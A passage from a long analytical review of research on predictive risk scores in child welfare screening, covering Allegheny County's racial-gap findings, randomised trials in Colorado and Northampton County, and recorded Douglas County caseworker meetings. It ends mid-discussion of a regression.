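Here β0 is the gap before the tool, β1 is the change for white children's referrals, and β2 is the change in the gap. The gap was 10.9 percentage points and fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. In this simplest version, the rate for white children's referrals barely changed, while the rate for Black children's fell by about four points. When the researchers compared referrals with the same score and similar allegations, reporters and children, the gap was 6.4 points and fell by 3.1.

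β2 measures the tool's effect only if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. Cheng and colleagues doubted that anyone could establish this. The gap had also narrowed in their data, but the county had introduced the tool for all screening at once and had changed other practices around the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues knew of no other change tied to the launch, though the new home-visit rules came only four months later. They controlled for the kinds of allegation and reporter, which a change in state law had affected. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) noted that the 2019 evaluation had found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes.

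The year-by-year results are less encouraging than the average. The gap dropped sharply in the tool's first year, then widened again. The reduction lasted only among high-scoring referrals.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the racial gap varied less among screeners after the launch. The 2019 evaluation, by contrast, found no significant gain in consistency among 11 screeners. The newer comparison covers 29 screeners, but some handled as few as 20 calls in a period, so few that a large gap can easily appear by chance.

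### Two baselines

Comparing the three ways of deciding shows that the two main findings are consistent. Each figure is the percentage-point gap between the screening rates for Black and white children.

| Who decides | Cheng and colleagues (children) | Rittenhouse and colleagues (referrals) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, before the tool | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| The score alone, in theory | 20 | not calculated |
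| People with the score | 9 | about 7.6 |

When workers had the score, the racial gap was 11 points narrower than the score alone would have produced, and two or three points narrower than when workers decided without it. Workers and the tool may therefore each have reduced the other's disparity.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the algorithm-only comparison as purely theoretical because the designers never meant the tool to run without staff. They are right that an agency deciding whether to adopt a score should compare it with what its staff do now. But a manager who wants staff to override the score less often is moving the agency closer to following the score alone, and Cheng and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how that would affect racial gaps.

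The gap can also narrow without a drop in investigations of Black families. Logan Stapleton, one of Cheng's co-authors, said in a news report carried by the Pulitzer Center that "it's not decreasing the impact among Black families." In his team's data, the share of Black children screened in rose from 52.5% before the tool to 61.8% after it. The gap narrowed because the share of white children rose more, from 41.2% to 52.8%. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead found that the share of Black children's referrals screened in fell. They counted referrals rather than children, and their baseline began in 2010, while Cheng's began in 2015, when screening rates had been dropping for some time.

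### Measuring unwarranted disparity

A gap in screening rates can be justified, because an agency should investigate more children from a group that is in more danger. To isolate the unwarranted part of the gap, researchers have to compare children at the same risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues defined a child as at risk if the child would enter foster care within six months after the agency closed the referral.

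The difficulty is that nobody can observe this for a child whom staff screened in. Suppose that staff receive 1,000 referrals and close 500, and that 30 of the closed ones lead to foster care within six months. If another 30 of the investigated children would have ended up there without an investigation, the true number at risk was 60 and staff caught half. If 70 would have, the true number was 100 and staff caught 70%. In general:

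Share of at-risk referrals screened in = 1 − m/μ

Here m is the share of all referrals that staff closed and that then led to foster care. The records include m but not μ, the true share of referrals at risk. A similar calculation gives the screening rate for referrals not at risk. The unwarranted disparity is the difference between Black and white children's screening rates, averaged over the two levels of risk.

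Random assignment of referrals to screeners would help to estimate μ, because strict and lenient screeners would then decide on comparable families. Referrals in Allegheny did not appear to reach screeners at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues could only calculate a range for the unwarranted disparity, using a method that Baron, Doyle, Emanuel and Hull had used in Michigan. The disparity was between 8.8 and about 10.4 points before the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 points afterwards. By this measure, differences in risk explained little of the original gap, and roughly 30% of the unwarranted part disappeared.

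The measure uses foster care as a sign of real maltreatment. But the Michigan study found that Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny also removed Black children too readily, the measure would count some of them as at risk when they were not, and would understate the unwarranted disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the tool probably did not change such errors. This is a reasonable defence of their finding that the disparity fell, but not of their estimate of its size. They got similar results when they used later investigations instead of foster care.

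### High scores and the default to investigate

Most of the change occurred among referrals with scores from 18 to 20, where the gap fell from 9.2 points by 6.0 points, or 65%. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this mainly to the default to investigate, which the county now calls the high-risk protocol. When a referral qualifies for the protocol, the screener now sees a notice instead of a score.

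Before the tool, staff closed a larger share of high-scoring referrals for white families than for Black families. A default towards investigation therefore affects white families more, and the two rates converge. Other results fit this account. The share of referrals that staff closed but where the child entered foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. The improvement came from the high-scoring group, so the agency seems to have caught some serious cases it used to miss.

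The default also subjected more high-scoring families to investigations that did not lead to foster care within six months. Some of these families may have received useful help, and such investigations became less common among lower-scoring families. Across all scores, the proportion of referrals that staff investigated without finding grounds for any allegation fell by 18% for both races.

The glitch is a problem for this explanation because it hid most of the flags, yet staff still screened in the affected referrals about as often. If the default had caused the narrowing, the effect should have been weak until the county fixed the fault. Rittenhouse and colleagues disregarded the glitch on the grounds that it affected only a small fraction of referrals, which is hard to reconcile with Fogliato and colleagues' finding that most displayed scores were wrong, though usually only slightly. Rittenhouse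 and colleagues also grouped referrals by a score recalculated with the latest model, so their high-scoring group does not exactly match the referrals that carried a flag. The default is still the most likely explanation, but their analysis does not separate its effect from the effect of staff seeing a high score.

Cheng and colleagues were wary of this default and advised agencies to treat even partial automation cautiously, in case it discourages useful disagreement. In their data, supervisors overrode the flag for 21% of flagged children. By the researchers' measure, staff made the correct decision for 37.5% of flagged children, compared with 32.1% if they had investigated all of them. This suggests that some overrides were worthwhile, though the earlier doubts about the measure still apply. A county could keep the default for its effect on the racial gap and still let supervisors override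 it.

### Removals from home

Allegheny's caseworkers do not see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they investigate. Before the tool, the agency was about 3.5 percentage points more likely to remove a child within three months of a referral if the child was Black.

For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could use abuse referrals, which the agency must investigate whatever the score, as a comparison group. They measured how much the racial gap in removals had changed among referrals that staff could close, then subtracted the change among abuse referrals. By this measure, the gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. In the estimate without controls, removals fell by about 1.4 points for Black children's referrals and rose by about 0.5 points for white children's.

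This result is less certain than the one for screening. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no change to a fall of 3.5 points. The county's records of abuse referrals before 2015 no longer existed, so there was little data from before the launch to compare against. A simpler before-and-after analysis with more years of data showed a similar fall of 1.9 points, but it had no comparison group.

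### The county's larger figures

In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported much larger reductions in a summary of research, of 83% in the screening gap and 73% in the removal gap. The county took both numbers from a draft that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) had circulated in June 2023 under almost the same title.

| Gap between Black and white children | County summary, 2024 | Published paper, 2026 |
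|---|---|---|
| Screening, highest-risk referrals | down 83% (10.6 to 1.8 points) | down 65% (9.2 to 3.2 points) |
| Screening, all scores | down 46% | down 31% |
| Removal | down 73% (4.3 to 1.2 points), investigated referrals only | down 48% (3.5 to 1.8 points), all referrals |

The figures differ partly because they cover different referrals. The 83% applies only to the highest-risk referrals, and the summary's table gives 46% for screening as a whole. The 73% leaves out every referral that staff closed, while the published 48% includes them.

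The estimates were also smaller in the published paper than in the draft, even for the same group, perhaps partly because the periods differed. A chart in the county's summary compares decisions from 2013 to mid-2016 with those from July 2019 to December 2020, which includes the first months of the pandemic. The published analysis stops at September 2019 to exclude those months. The county also gives both of the larger figures on its web page, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, where a reader could easily take the 73% as applying to all referrals.

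The county cites two other studies as support, a later evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince and the Colorado trial. The trial has a stronger design because it was randomised. But Grimon and Mills ran it as part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, so it is not fully independent of the Allegheny paper.

Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume they would get the same results, especially from a score without a default. Eiermann, in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, makes a similar point about risk-scoring research in general, most of which covers a single jurisdiction.

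### The critics' case

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation, published an audit of the values built into the tool's design. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the main concern is the use of facts that a parent can never change. For example, a mother who once used county mental health services, perhaps for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, may get a higher score for years afterwards, however well she is doing. HRDAG objects that such predictors "offer no means of recourse for families marked by these indicators." Although the title refers to confirmed bias, the analysis found only that the tool could be discriminating against parents with disabilities.

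HRDAG lists race among the factors in the score, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues state that race is not a predictor. Even if race is left out, other design choices can affect racial groups differently. For example, screeners see only a household's highest score, so each additional child raises the chance of a high score, and referrals involving Black children tend to include more children.

Critics' broadest objection is that a model trained on past removals will learn any past bias against Black families. The 20-point gap under the score-only rule is consistent with learned bias, but also with Black children in the county facing more danger, for example because their families were poorer.

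Rittenhouse and colleagues favour the second explanation for much of the national gap. They cite research finding that poverty increases maltreatment, and that gaps in referrals and foster care shrink or reverse after accounting for income. They also accept the Michigan evidence that discrimination plays a part. The tool's designers have reported that children with higher scores had more hospital visits for injuries. This weakens the criticism that the model merely predicts the agency's own behaviour, but some Black families' scores could still be too high.

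The county partly met the objection when it stopped predicting whether someone would refer a child again. It made the change because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Neighbours who report Black families too readily can no longer directly affect the outcome the model predicts, though past referrals still count as inputs.

The county also replies that staff make the final decision and that racial gaps narrowed after it adopted the tool. Neither reply addresses HRDAG's complaint about disability. Cheng's team and Rittenhouse's team compared Black and white children, and a tool could narrow the gap between them while still scoring parents with a psychiatric history too high.

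## Colorado and Northampton County: randomised trials of showing workers a score

Allegheny County changed other rules around the time it introduced its score, so nobody can be sure what effect the score itself had. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide which families' scores staff can see. The two groups of families should then be alike in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from staff seeing the score. Researchers have run such trials in a large Colorado county, where teams saw the score while deciding whether to investigate, and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors saw it during investigations.

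### How the Colorado trial worked

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The first time a household appeared in a referral, software randomly assigned it to the tool group or the control group. Teams opened the same tool for both groups, but it showed scores only for households in the tool group. For those households, teams could see each child's score, with the highest displayed most prominently. Teams were supposed to record the result in their notes for both groups, and the rest of the meeting followed the usual routine.

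Grimon and Mills tied each assignment to the children's mother, because households often change, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. The Douglas County trial instead randomised teams and days, so a family without a score could get one at its next referral. This matters because 42% of the children in the larger county's trial were referred again before it ended.

The main analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The teams came from a pool of roughly 170 workers. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down a score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. Some may have looked at the score without writing it down, so actual use was probably higher.

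In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

Outcome = δ0 + δ1·(tool available) + controls for number of siblings + error

The effect of the tool is δ1. The controls correct for a coding error by the tool's developers that made the assignment depend on the number of siblings for some families. Because "tool available" counts every family in the tool group, whether or not the team looked at the score, managers can use δ1 to judge what happens if the agency gives staff this tool and lets them decide whether to use it.

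### The hospital harm index

Grimon and Mills used records of hospital and emergency visits from across Colorado to avoid judging the agency by its own records. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment and combined them into a harm index.

For each kind of visit, they calculated how far a child was from the control group's average:

z = (child's visits − average visits) / standard deviation

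The standard deviation measures how much the number of visits varies among children in the control group. The researchers averaged each child's six z values, then rescaled the result so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A higher number means more harm.

This method gives rare visits more weight. The control group had about 1.2 visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per 100 children. If no child had more than one, the standard deviation would be about 0.11, and a single visit would put a child nine standard deviations above average on that measure. An ordinary emergency visit adds far less. The researchers reasoned that one hospital visit means little, but that an unusual number of visits of several kinds is concerning.

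The analysis excluded medical visits in the first 30 days after a referral. An investigator may send a child to a doctor about an old, untreated condition, and counting that visit would make a good investigation look harmful.

### Fewer injuries with the same number of investigations

Children in the tool group scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on the harm index (p = 0.046). If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one trial in 22. Children who entered foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not, a gap about nine times as large as the tool's effect.

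The table shows the six kinds of visit. A single visit can count in more than one row.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, control group | Change with tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Emergency visit that better care might have prevented | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
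| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment diagnosis | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six fell, but none of the changes is significant at the usual 5% level. Visits for injuries fell by 21%, or 3.4 per 100 children, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more.

Teams screened in about 30% of the children in each group and spent about the same time discussing them, so the agency did not achieve the result by visiting more families. Parents also did not seem to be avoiding hospitals, since children's total number of hospital visits hardly changed.

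Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on removals or later referrals. The trial was much too small to settle whether removals changed, as it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change. It's more surprising that later referrals didn't fall. The researchers suspect that referrals are a noisy measure of harm, because they depend on who happens to see the child. Referrals from the police, which investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools rose by 7.6%, but either change could easily be due to chance.

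### How a score might help people who do not follow it

Teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, with or without the tool.

One explanation is that the score left out the allegation, which often decides whether a team investigates. Many high-scoring children also had an open case already, and within the previous year the agency had investigated 30% of those with the highest score. Another visit might add little for such a child, even one in real danger. The model predicted how likely the agency was to remove a child, whereas a team had to decide whether an investigation would do any good.

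Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams choose better among children at every level of risk. Their main test uses the children whose referrals staff closed without investigating. Random assignment had put the two groups at equal risk at the start, so if these children came to less harm in the tool group, staff must have sent investigators to more of the children who needed them. Harm among these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group, a result significant only at the 10% level.

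The investigations give some independent support. Investigators found an injury in 6% of the control-group children they visited and about 11% of those in the tool group. They did not normally see the score, so they are unlikely to have simply looked harder at high-scoring children.

Better choices can explain the whole drop in harm only if investigations work very well. Staff closed 70% of referrals, so the 0.06 drop among those children accounts for about 0.04 of the overall 0.05. But if the closed referrals were safer, the investigated children must have started out in more danger, by the same total amount. They ended up no worse off than the investigated children in the control group, so the investigations must have prevented all of that extra harm. This is possible, and the researchers cite other ongoing work that also finds health benefits from investigations, but the estimates are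 so uncertain that the true figures could easily be different.

### What the teams wrote down

To learn how the score changed the discussions, Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes. They sorted the language of about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, then tested how well the topics in a set of notes predicted whether the team could see a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.55, so the discussions had changed only a little.

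The researchers then searched for particular words. Teams with the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). The increase in time words was among children with medium or high scores, who had more history to discuss.

The researchers' explanation is that the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's past, so they could spend less effort piecing it together and more on what had changed. For example, a team that knows a mother has a long record of drug referrals can ask whether the latest caller has seen something new or is repeating an old concern.

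This is plausible, but word counts are weak evidence for it. A worker might write "prior" just to explain why a score was high. The reminder to think about family history may also have mattered more than the number itself, and the researchers say they cannot rule this out. The routine of opening the tool is a less likely explanation, because teams did that for both groups.

Almost all the benefit came from complicated referrals. The tool reduced harm when the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", as they did for about half the children, and when the team talked for 15 minutes or more. Harm fell most among the 16% of children who had recently been to hospital for a reason linked to maltreatment. In other cases, the tool made practically no difference. This fits the idea that a summary helps most when a team has a lot to think about, though there was also more harm to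 prevent among these children.

At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool summarised only family history. Many screeners in Allegheny County knew much less about their tool. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff are better at combining their own judgement with a score when they know they have information the model lacks, but the trial did not compare teams with and without this knowledge.

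### Would the score have done better alone?

No group of families in the trial had the score decide for them, because state law settles some decisions whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead calculated what might have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, keeping the number of investigations the same. They took the control-group children, whose staff had no score, and sorted them into four groups:

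| | Score in the top 30% | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the harm recorded | Assume that closing the referral would have made no difference |
| Staff closed the referral | Use the harm recorded, minus an assumed benefit from investigating | Use the harm recorded |

For the bottom-left group, the researchers tried a range of assumed benefits from investigation. For example, an investigation that lowers harm by 0.5 standard deviations would have reduced a child's index score from 0.8 to 0.3. They did not let any child's score fall below the value for having no hospital visits of these kinds.

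The assumption about the top-right group favours the score, because in reality some of those children would have come to harm without an investigation. The calculation therefore gives a best case for the score-only rule, in which the rule can't do worse than staff working without a tool.

Staff with the tool still did slightly better than this best case, as long as an investigation lowers harm by less than one standard deviation. That condition is reasonable, since one standard deviation is about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. But the difference between staff and the rule is small enough that it could be due to chance. The argument that staff do better than the score alone therefore depends mainly on how much the assumptions favour the score.

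A more accurate model might change the answer. The researchers also considered a hypothetical rule that perfectly identified the children who would later suffer the most harm. If investigations were effective enough, this rule would have done better than staff with the tool. No agency could use it, because nobody knows a child's future when a referral arrives, but the result suggests there is room for better predictions.

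### Would following the score more closely have helped?

The second comparison is closer to a choice that agencies face. Grimon and Mills asked whether staff with the tool should have investigated more of the children with the highest scores, as they would under Allegheny County's default. If staff were wrongly closing referrals that scored 20, the children in them should have had an unusually high number of hospital visits afterwards.

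Without the tool, children who scored 20 and whose referrals staff closed ended up almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average for harm, so a default to investigate might well have helped them. When staff could see the score, similar children ended up only 0.1 standard deviations above average. This fall is large but uncertain (p = 0.07). Staff had apparently become better at telling which high-scoring children needed a visit, and forcing them to investigate the rest would have brought little benefit for the burden.

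This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that Allegheny's default caught some serious cases. A default can lead to better decisions than staff make without a score, yet add little when staff already use the score well. No trial has tested the same score with and without a default.

The researchers also calculated that the score-only rule would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did on their own. Low-income children in the control group suffered more harm, so some of the extra investigations might have been justified. But the rule did not appear to reduce harm to Hispanic or low-income children any more than staff with the tool did. Like the comparison by Cheng and colleagues in Allegheny, this suggests that staff can reduce the disparities that a score would produce.

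### How secure is the Colorado result?

The trial's strengths are that Grimon and Mills registered their plans in advance, assigned the tool at random, and used hospital records from outside the agency. But the main result is only just significant, and its significance depends on the period and outcome measured. The main analysis excludes the first 30 days after the referral. Excluding the first 60 days gives a p value of 0.027, and excluding none gives 0.055. A simple count of hospital visits in any of the six categories gives 0.10, although this measure mostly reflects high-priority visits.

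The researchers registered the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the index that combines them. The index is built in a fairly standard way, and most alternative indexes produce similar results. Its result still deserves less trust than one measured exactly as planned.

The most striking finding came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Children in the tool group were 60% less likely to be in the worst 1% on the harm index (p = 0.004). That worst 1% is about 47 children, roughly 31 in the control group and 16 in the tool group. The finding may well be real, but some of these children were probably siblings, and a few families could have changed the result a great deal.

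The cost estimate also depends on the drop in extreme harm being real. The researchers assumed that the tool had spared 20 children from maltreatment and that each case costs the public at least $62,500, for a total saving of $1.25 million. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, so a quarter of the estimated saving would have covered it.

One check supports the main result. For 11% of the children in the tool group, staff tried to see the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about the same as the control group, as expected if seeing the score made the difference. The check is weak, though, because a group this small might show no difference even if something else had caused the effect.

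Some numbers have changed between drafts. An earlier version put the fall in injuries at 29%. Grimon and Mills report that a software error in earlier versions made the narrowing of health gaps between groups of children appear highly statistically significant. The corrected estimates still suggest that the gaps narrowed by more than half, but none of the changes is statistically significant. Another draft included 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow team that did not use the tool. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing these corrections, which also show how easily a result of this size can change.

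The random assignment was imperfect too. Of the 6,852 children the software assigned, about a third are missing from the analysis, mostly because they had appeared in a pilot, had a sibling already in the trial, or never went before an ordinary team. The coding error also overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. Another 80 children in the control group became visible to the tool because their families changed. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those 80, the estimate is slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

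Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but its developers supplied the scores and ran the assignment. An independent team repeating the trial elsewhere would settle more than any further analysis of these 4,681 children. The county is about 92% white, is richer than average, and investigates a smaller share of referrals than most American agencies, so the results might differ in a big city.

### Black children in the Colorado trial

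The evidence on race is much weaker. The agency recorded only 170 of the children, or 3.6%, as Black. According to the regression, staff without the tool investigated about 69% of Black children with below-median scores and 27% of other children with below-median scores. With the tool, the rates were about 32% and 30%. The paper's text describes the gap without the tool as 60 percentage points, but the regression gives 43.

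If this is right, a low score stopped staff from needlessly investigating many Black families. Grimon and Mills saw no clear increase in harm among the Black children whom staff left alone, but they had too few cases to detect one reliably. Some of the subgroups they compared had as few as 23 Black children, so a single family with four children could shift the rate of harm by 17 percentage points.

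The preregistered method, which used the full 1 to 20 score instead of splitting children at the median, gave a smaller and statistically insignificant effect. So did adding hospital records of race. In Allegheny County, most of the narrowing of the racial gap was among the highest scores, where the default applied. In the Colorado county, which had no default, the change was among low scores. A score might reduce racial gaps in both ways, but the Colorado trial is too small to establish the effect among low scores.

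### Northampton County: scores for supervisors

Baron and colleagues tested a score at a later stage, in a trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score alongside the standard case records. In the advocacy report *Recognize*, Brodsky (2026) calls the county's software the Northampton Decision Aid Tool.

When supervisors had the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps had widened in decisions or outcomes. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The size matters a great deal for foster care, because a few extra placements among children in grave danger would be easy to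 defend, but a large increase would need strong evidence that the children were better off.

In StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron said the score was meant to nudge supervisors and workers to pay particular attention to a family, without telling them to remove the child. Placements rose anyway. Closer attention may have revealed dangers staff would otherwise have missed, or a high score may have made removal seem safer than leaving the child at home. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what supervisors learned about each family after seeing its score.

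Baron sees the drop in later referrals as a sign that children were safer. It may be, but some of the drop could come directly from the extra placements. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents, so neighbours and teachers have less reason to report the parents. A drop in referrals among children who stayed at home would be better evidence, and hospital records like those in Colorado would be better still.

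### What each trial changed

The two trials were similar in size but tested different decisions.

| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the score | A team deciding whether to investigate | A supervisor overseeing investigations |
| Decisions about high-scoring children | Investigated about as often as before | More services and foster care |
| Main sign of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm | Fewer later referrals |
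| Change in removals | None detected, but the trial was too small | Increased for the highest-risk children |

In Northampton, only the highest-risk children got more services and placements, whereas staff in Colorado did not focus on high scores. The timing may explain this, because a screening team often has to follow the law on the latest allegation, whatever the family's history, while a supervisor in an open investigation has more freedom to order another visit or offer a service. The Colorado teams also discussed each score as a group, which could have tempered their response to high scores. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams with the tool narrowed health gaps more, but the trial did not randomise team size.

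The Colorado trial is the better guide to using a score at the hotline, and the Northampton trial to using one in supervision. Some agencies use scores at both points, which neither trial tested. StateScoop reported that Idaho planned to give scores to intake workers and supervisors, and Brodsky describes the model as now in use across the state. If a high score first led to an investigation and then increased a supervisor's concern, the same old records would in effect count twice.

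### Los Angeles County's supervisor alerts

Los Angeles County also gives its score to supervisors. Three offices began using the tool in August 2021 (Los Angeles County DCFS, *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot*, 2022). It uses a family's history and the current allegations to pick out investigations that need "enhanced support" (Kalisher and Abendroth, *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring*, 2022). Supervisors see a flag on their list of open referrals and a new summary of data. Kalisher and Abendroth looked at how staff were using the system, so their report can't show whether children were safer.

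Los Angeles County has since claimed that safety improved, in the DCFS press release *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024). Brodsky repeats a claim that deaths and near-deaths fell by 23% and repeat referrals by about 20%. Her source is a county slide presentation from September 2024, and no published evaluation supports the figures. The web version of her report, from FREOPP, attributes the same percentages to Allegheny County.

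Even if the percentages are right, a fall after the introduction of a tool is weak evidence that the tool caused it. The county introduced this one together with other help for difficult investigations, and that help might have caused the fall. Deaths and near-deaths are also rare, so the numbers in three offices can vary widely from year to year. If an office starts a project after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever the office does. A trial with a control group largely removes these problems, because families without a score would go through the same good and bad years.

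Los Angeles County has extended the model's use without such a trial. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development and early operation of a new process called Enhanced Referral Review, which began in July 2025. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the Allegheny tool.

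## Douglas County: recorded meetings in which caseworkers discuss the score

Grimon and Mills had only typed notes to show how a score changed a team's discussion, but researchers in Douglas County could listen to recordings. The county videotaped 52 screening meetings soon after it introduced its score in 2019. Eleven recordings did not save properly, and in January 2026 Eiermann and colleagues published a study of the other 41, which covered 207 referrals. None of the four researchers had helped to build the tool. Three of them also ran the county's randomised trial, under which some of the recorded teams could see scores and others could not.

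### A meeting in order

A team usually got through about five referrals in a meeting and spent 12 minutes on each, though a referral could take anywhere from one minute to 40. The team first spent about three minutes on the family's history, looking up the child's earlier contact with the agency and the parents' court records. It then spent four and a half minutes on the new report and just under three minutes deliberating.

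Most referrals were hard to judge. A teacher might report a bruise without knowing how the child got it, or a father in the middle of a divorce might accuse the mother. Some families had such long histories that the team struggled to tell which parts mattered to the new allegation. The quick decisions involved families with no history and reports that clearly fell short of abuse or neglect.

Teams in the trial's tool group opened the score only after reaching a decision, and were then supposed to take it into account. The tool ran once a day, at the close of business, so a referral that arrived after 5 pm had no score the next morning. Teams sometimes guessed what the score would have been.

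### How teams reacted to the score

When the score matched the team's decision, the team welcomed it and moved on to the next referral. One caseworker said that a low score "makes sense", and another said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". Eiermann and colleagues never heard anyone question a score that matched the team's decision.

Teams had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. After discussing one complicated referral, a team was still unsure whether to investigate. The score turned out to be 8, which a caseworker said was about how they already felt. Another called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third found middle scores "useless". Screeners in Allegheny County had the same complaint about scores from 10 to 14.

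The teams seem to have read the score as a mark out of 20, which makes an 8 look middling. The screen also showed the chance of removal, which was below 5% for every score under 9, but nobody in the transcripts discussed the percentages. A team that had read them might have found the 8 fairly reassuring. But it was not an especially low score for Douglas County, because the developers had set the bands using the whole Denver area, and Douglas County's families tend to score lower.

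Teams often expected a particular score, based mostly on the family's history, and sometimes made a game of guessing it. One caseworker guessed 8 and, after hearing that the history was "not too bad", decided to "stick with 8". Teams spent the most discussion on scores that conflicted with their own view, but mostly to explain why the score was wrong.

### Were the workers right about the model?

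Workers explained conflicting scores by saying that the model gave too much weight to history or to single facts such as drinking, or that it lacked context. Readers can check these explanations against the list of predictors that Vaithianathan and colleagues published. The final model's predictors came from a pool of 460.

| What the predictors describe | Number |
|---|---|
| The family's use of public benefits | 218 |
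| Past child welfare and juvenile justice contact | 155 |
| Ages and genders | 51 |
| Who is named in the new referral, and in what role | 26 |
| Open court and child welfare cases | 10 |

The workers were right that the score depended on the family's history and not on the caller's new allegations. In one referral, a child had been hurt in an altercation with the mother, but the injury could not affect the score. A caseworker said that the team would investigate regardless of the score, and that the score would be a 1 without the family's earlier records.

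Some workers treated old records as irrelevant. One team closed a referral that scored 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. But an earlier investigation is a poor reason to expect no further trouble. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated scores for referrals from January 2016 to April 2017, before the tool existed. Staff had closed the referrals of more than 40% of children with a score of 20, and within two years, 27% of those children had been referred again and placed in care.

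The workers' complaints about single facts were mostly mistaken. One team attributed a high score to "the alcohol", although the report said the parents had been sober for two weeks. The model did not use the text of the report or parents' criminal records, so neither a new allegation of drinking nor a drink-driving conviction could have raised the score. An old allegation might have raised it, because the model counted earlier referrals by type. Workers also suspected that the presence of young children affected the score. This is possible because age was a predictor, but Vaithianathan and colleagues did not publish the weights.

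Twice, workers said that a death in the family should produce a high score. If the death appeared only in the new report, the score could not have reflected it. Teams also read criminal records at the start of each discussion and often seemed to assume, mistakenly, that the model used them too. A worker who makes this mistake could take a low score to mean that the parent's convictions do not matter.

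The workers' strongest complaint is that the score misses context. In one case, they thought it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight, while the new concern was about a step-parent. The predictors recorded people's roles but not where the child slept. Workers also defended closing four referrals by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or a substance abuse counsellor. The model did include open cases, but an estimate of the chance of removal does not show whether another investigation would add anything.

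Workers sometimes made the same argument without citing a missing fact. In another referral that scored 19, this one about neglect, a caseworker thought the score was too high because the child had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school. These details may have been good reasons to think that the allegation did not meet the legal standard, but they were not evidence that the child's chance of removal was lower than the model estimated.

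There were better reasons to doubt the score, but Eiermann and colleagues do not report that anyone raised them. The county linked people to their records by name, date of birth and social security number, so a missing detail could leave a person's history out of the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues recommended extra matching rules, which the county adopted, but a mother's new partner might still appear to have no recorded history if nobody knew his date of birth. The developers also found that children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as others to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident, but among Black children the ratio was only 1.4. There were too few cases to establish that the difference was real, but the developers thought screeners should know about it.

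### The two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse because the report left out crucial facts. The score was 16. A caseworker then brought up the child's lacerations again, which might or might not have been scratches, and changed the others' minds.

The second referral alleged sexual abuse. The team had decided to close it because the child already had another open referral, but the score was 20 and a caseworker was no longer comfortable with that decision. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two. In both cases the score led the team to reconsider information it already had.

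The paper does not report how many of the 207 referrals had a score the team could see. If about half did, the score changed roughly one in fifty of those decisions.

The researchers also used logistic regression to test whether higher-scoring referrals were more likely to be investigated:

log(odds of screening in) = a + β × score

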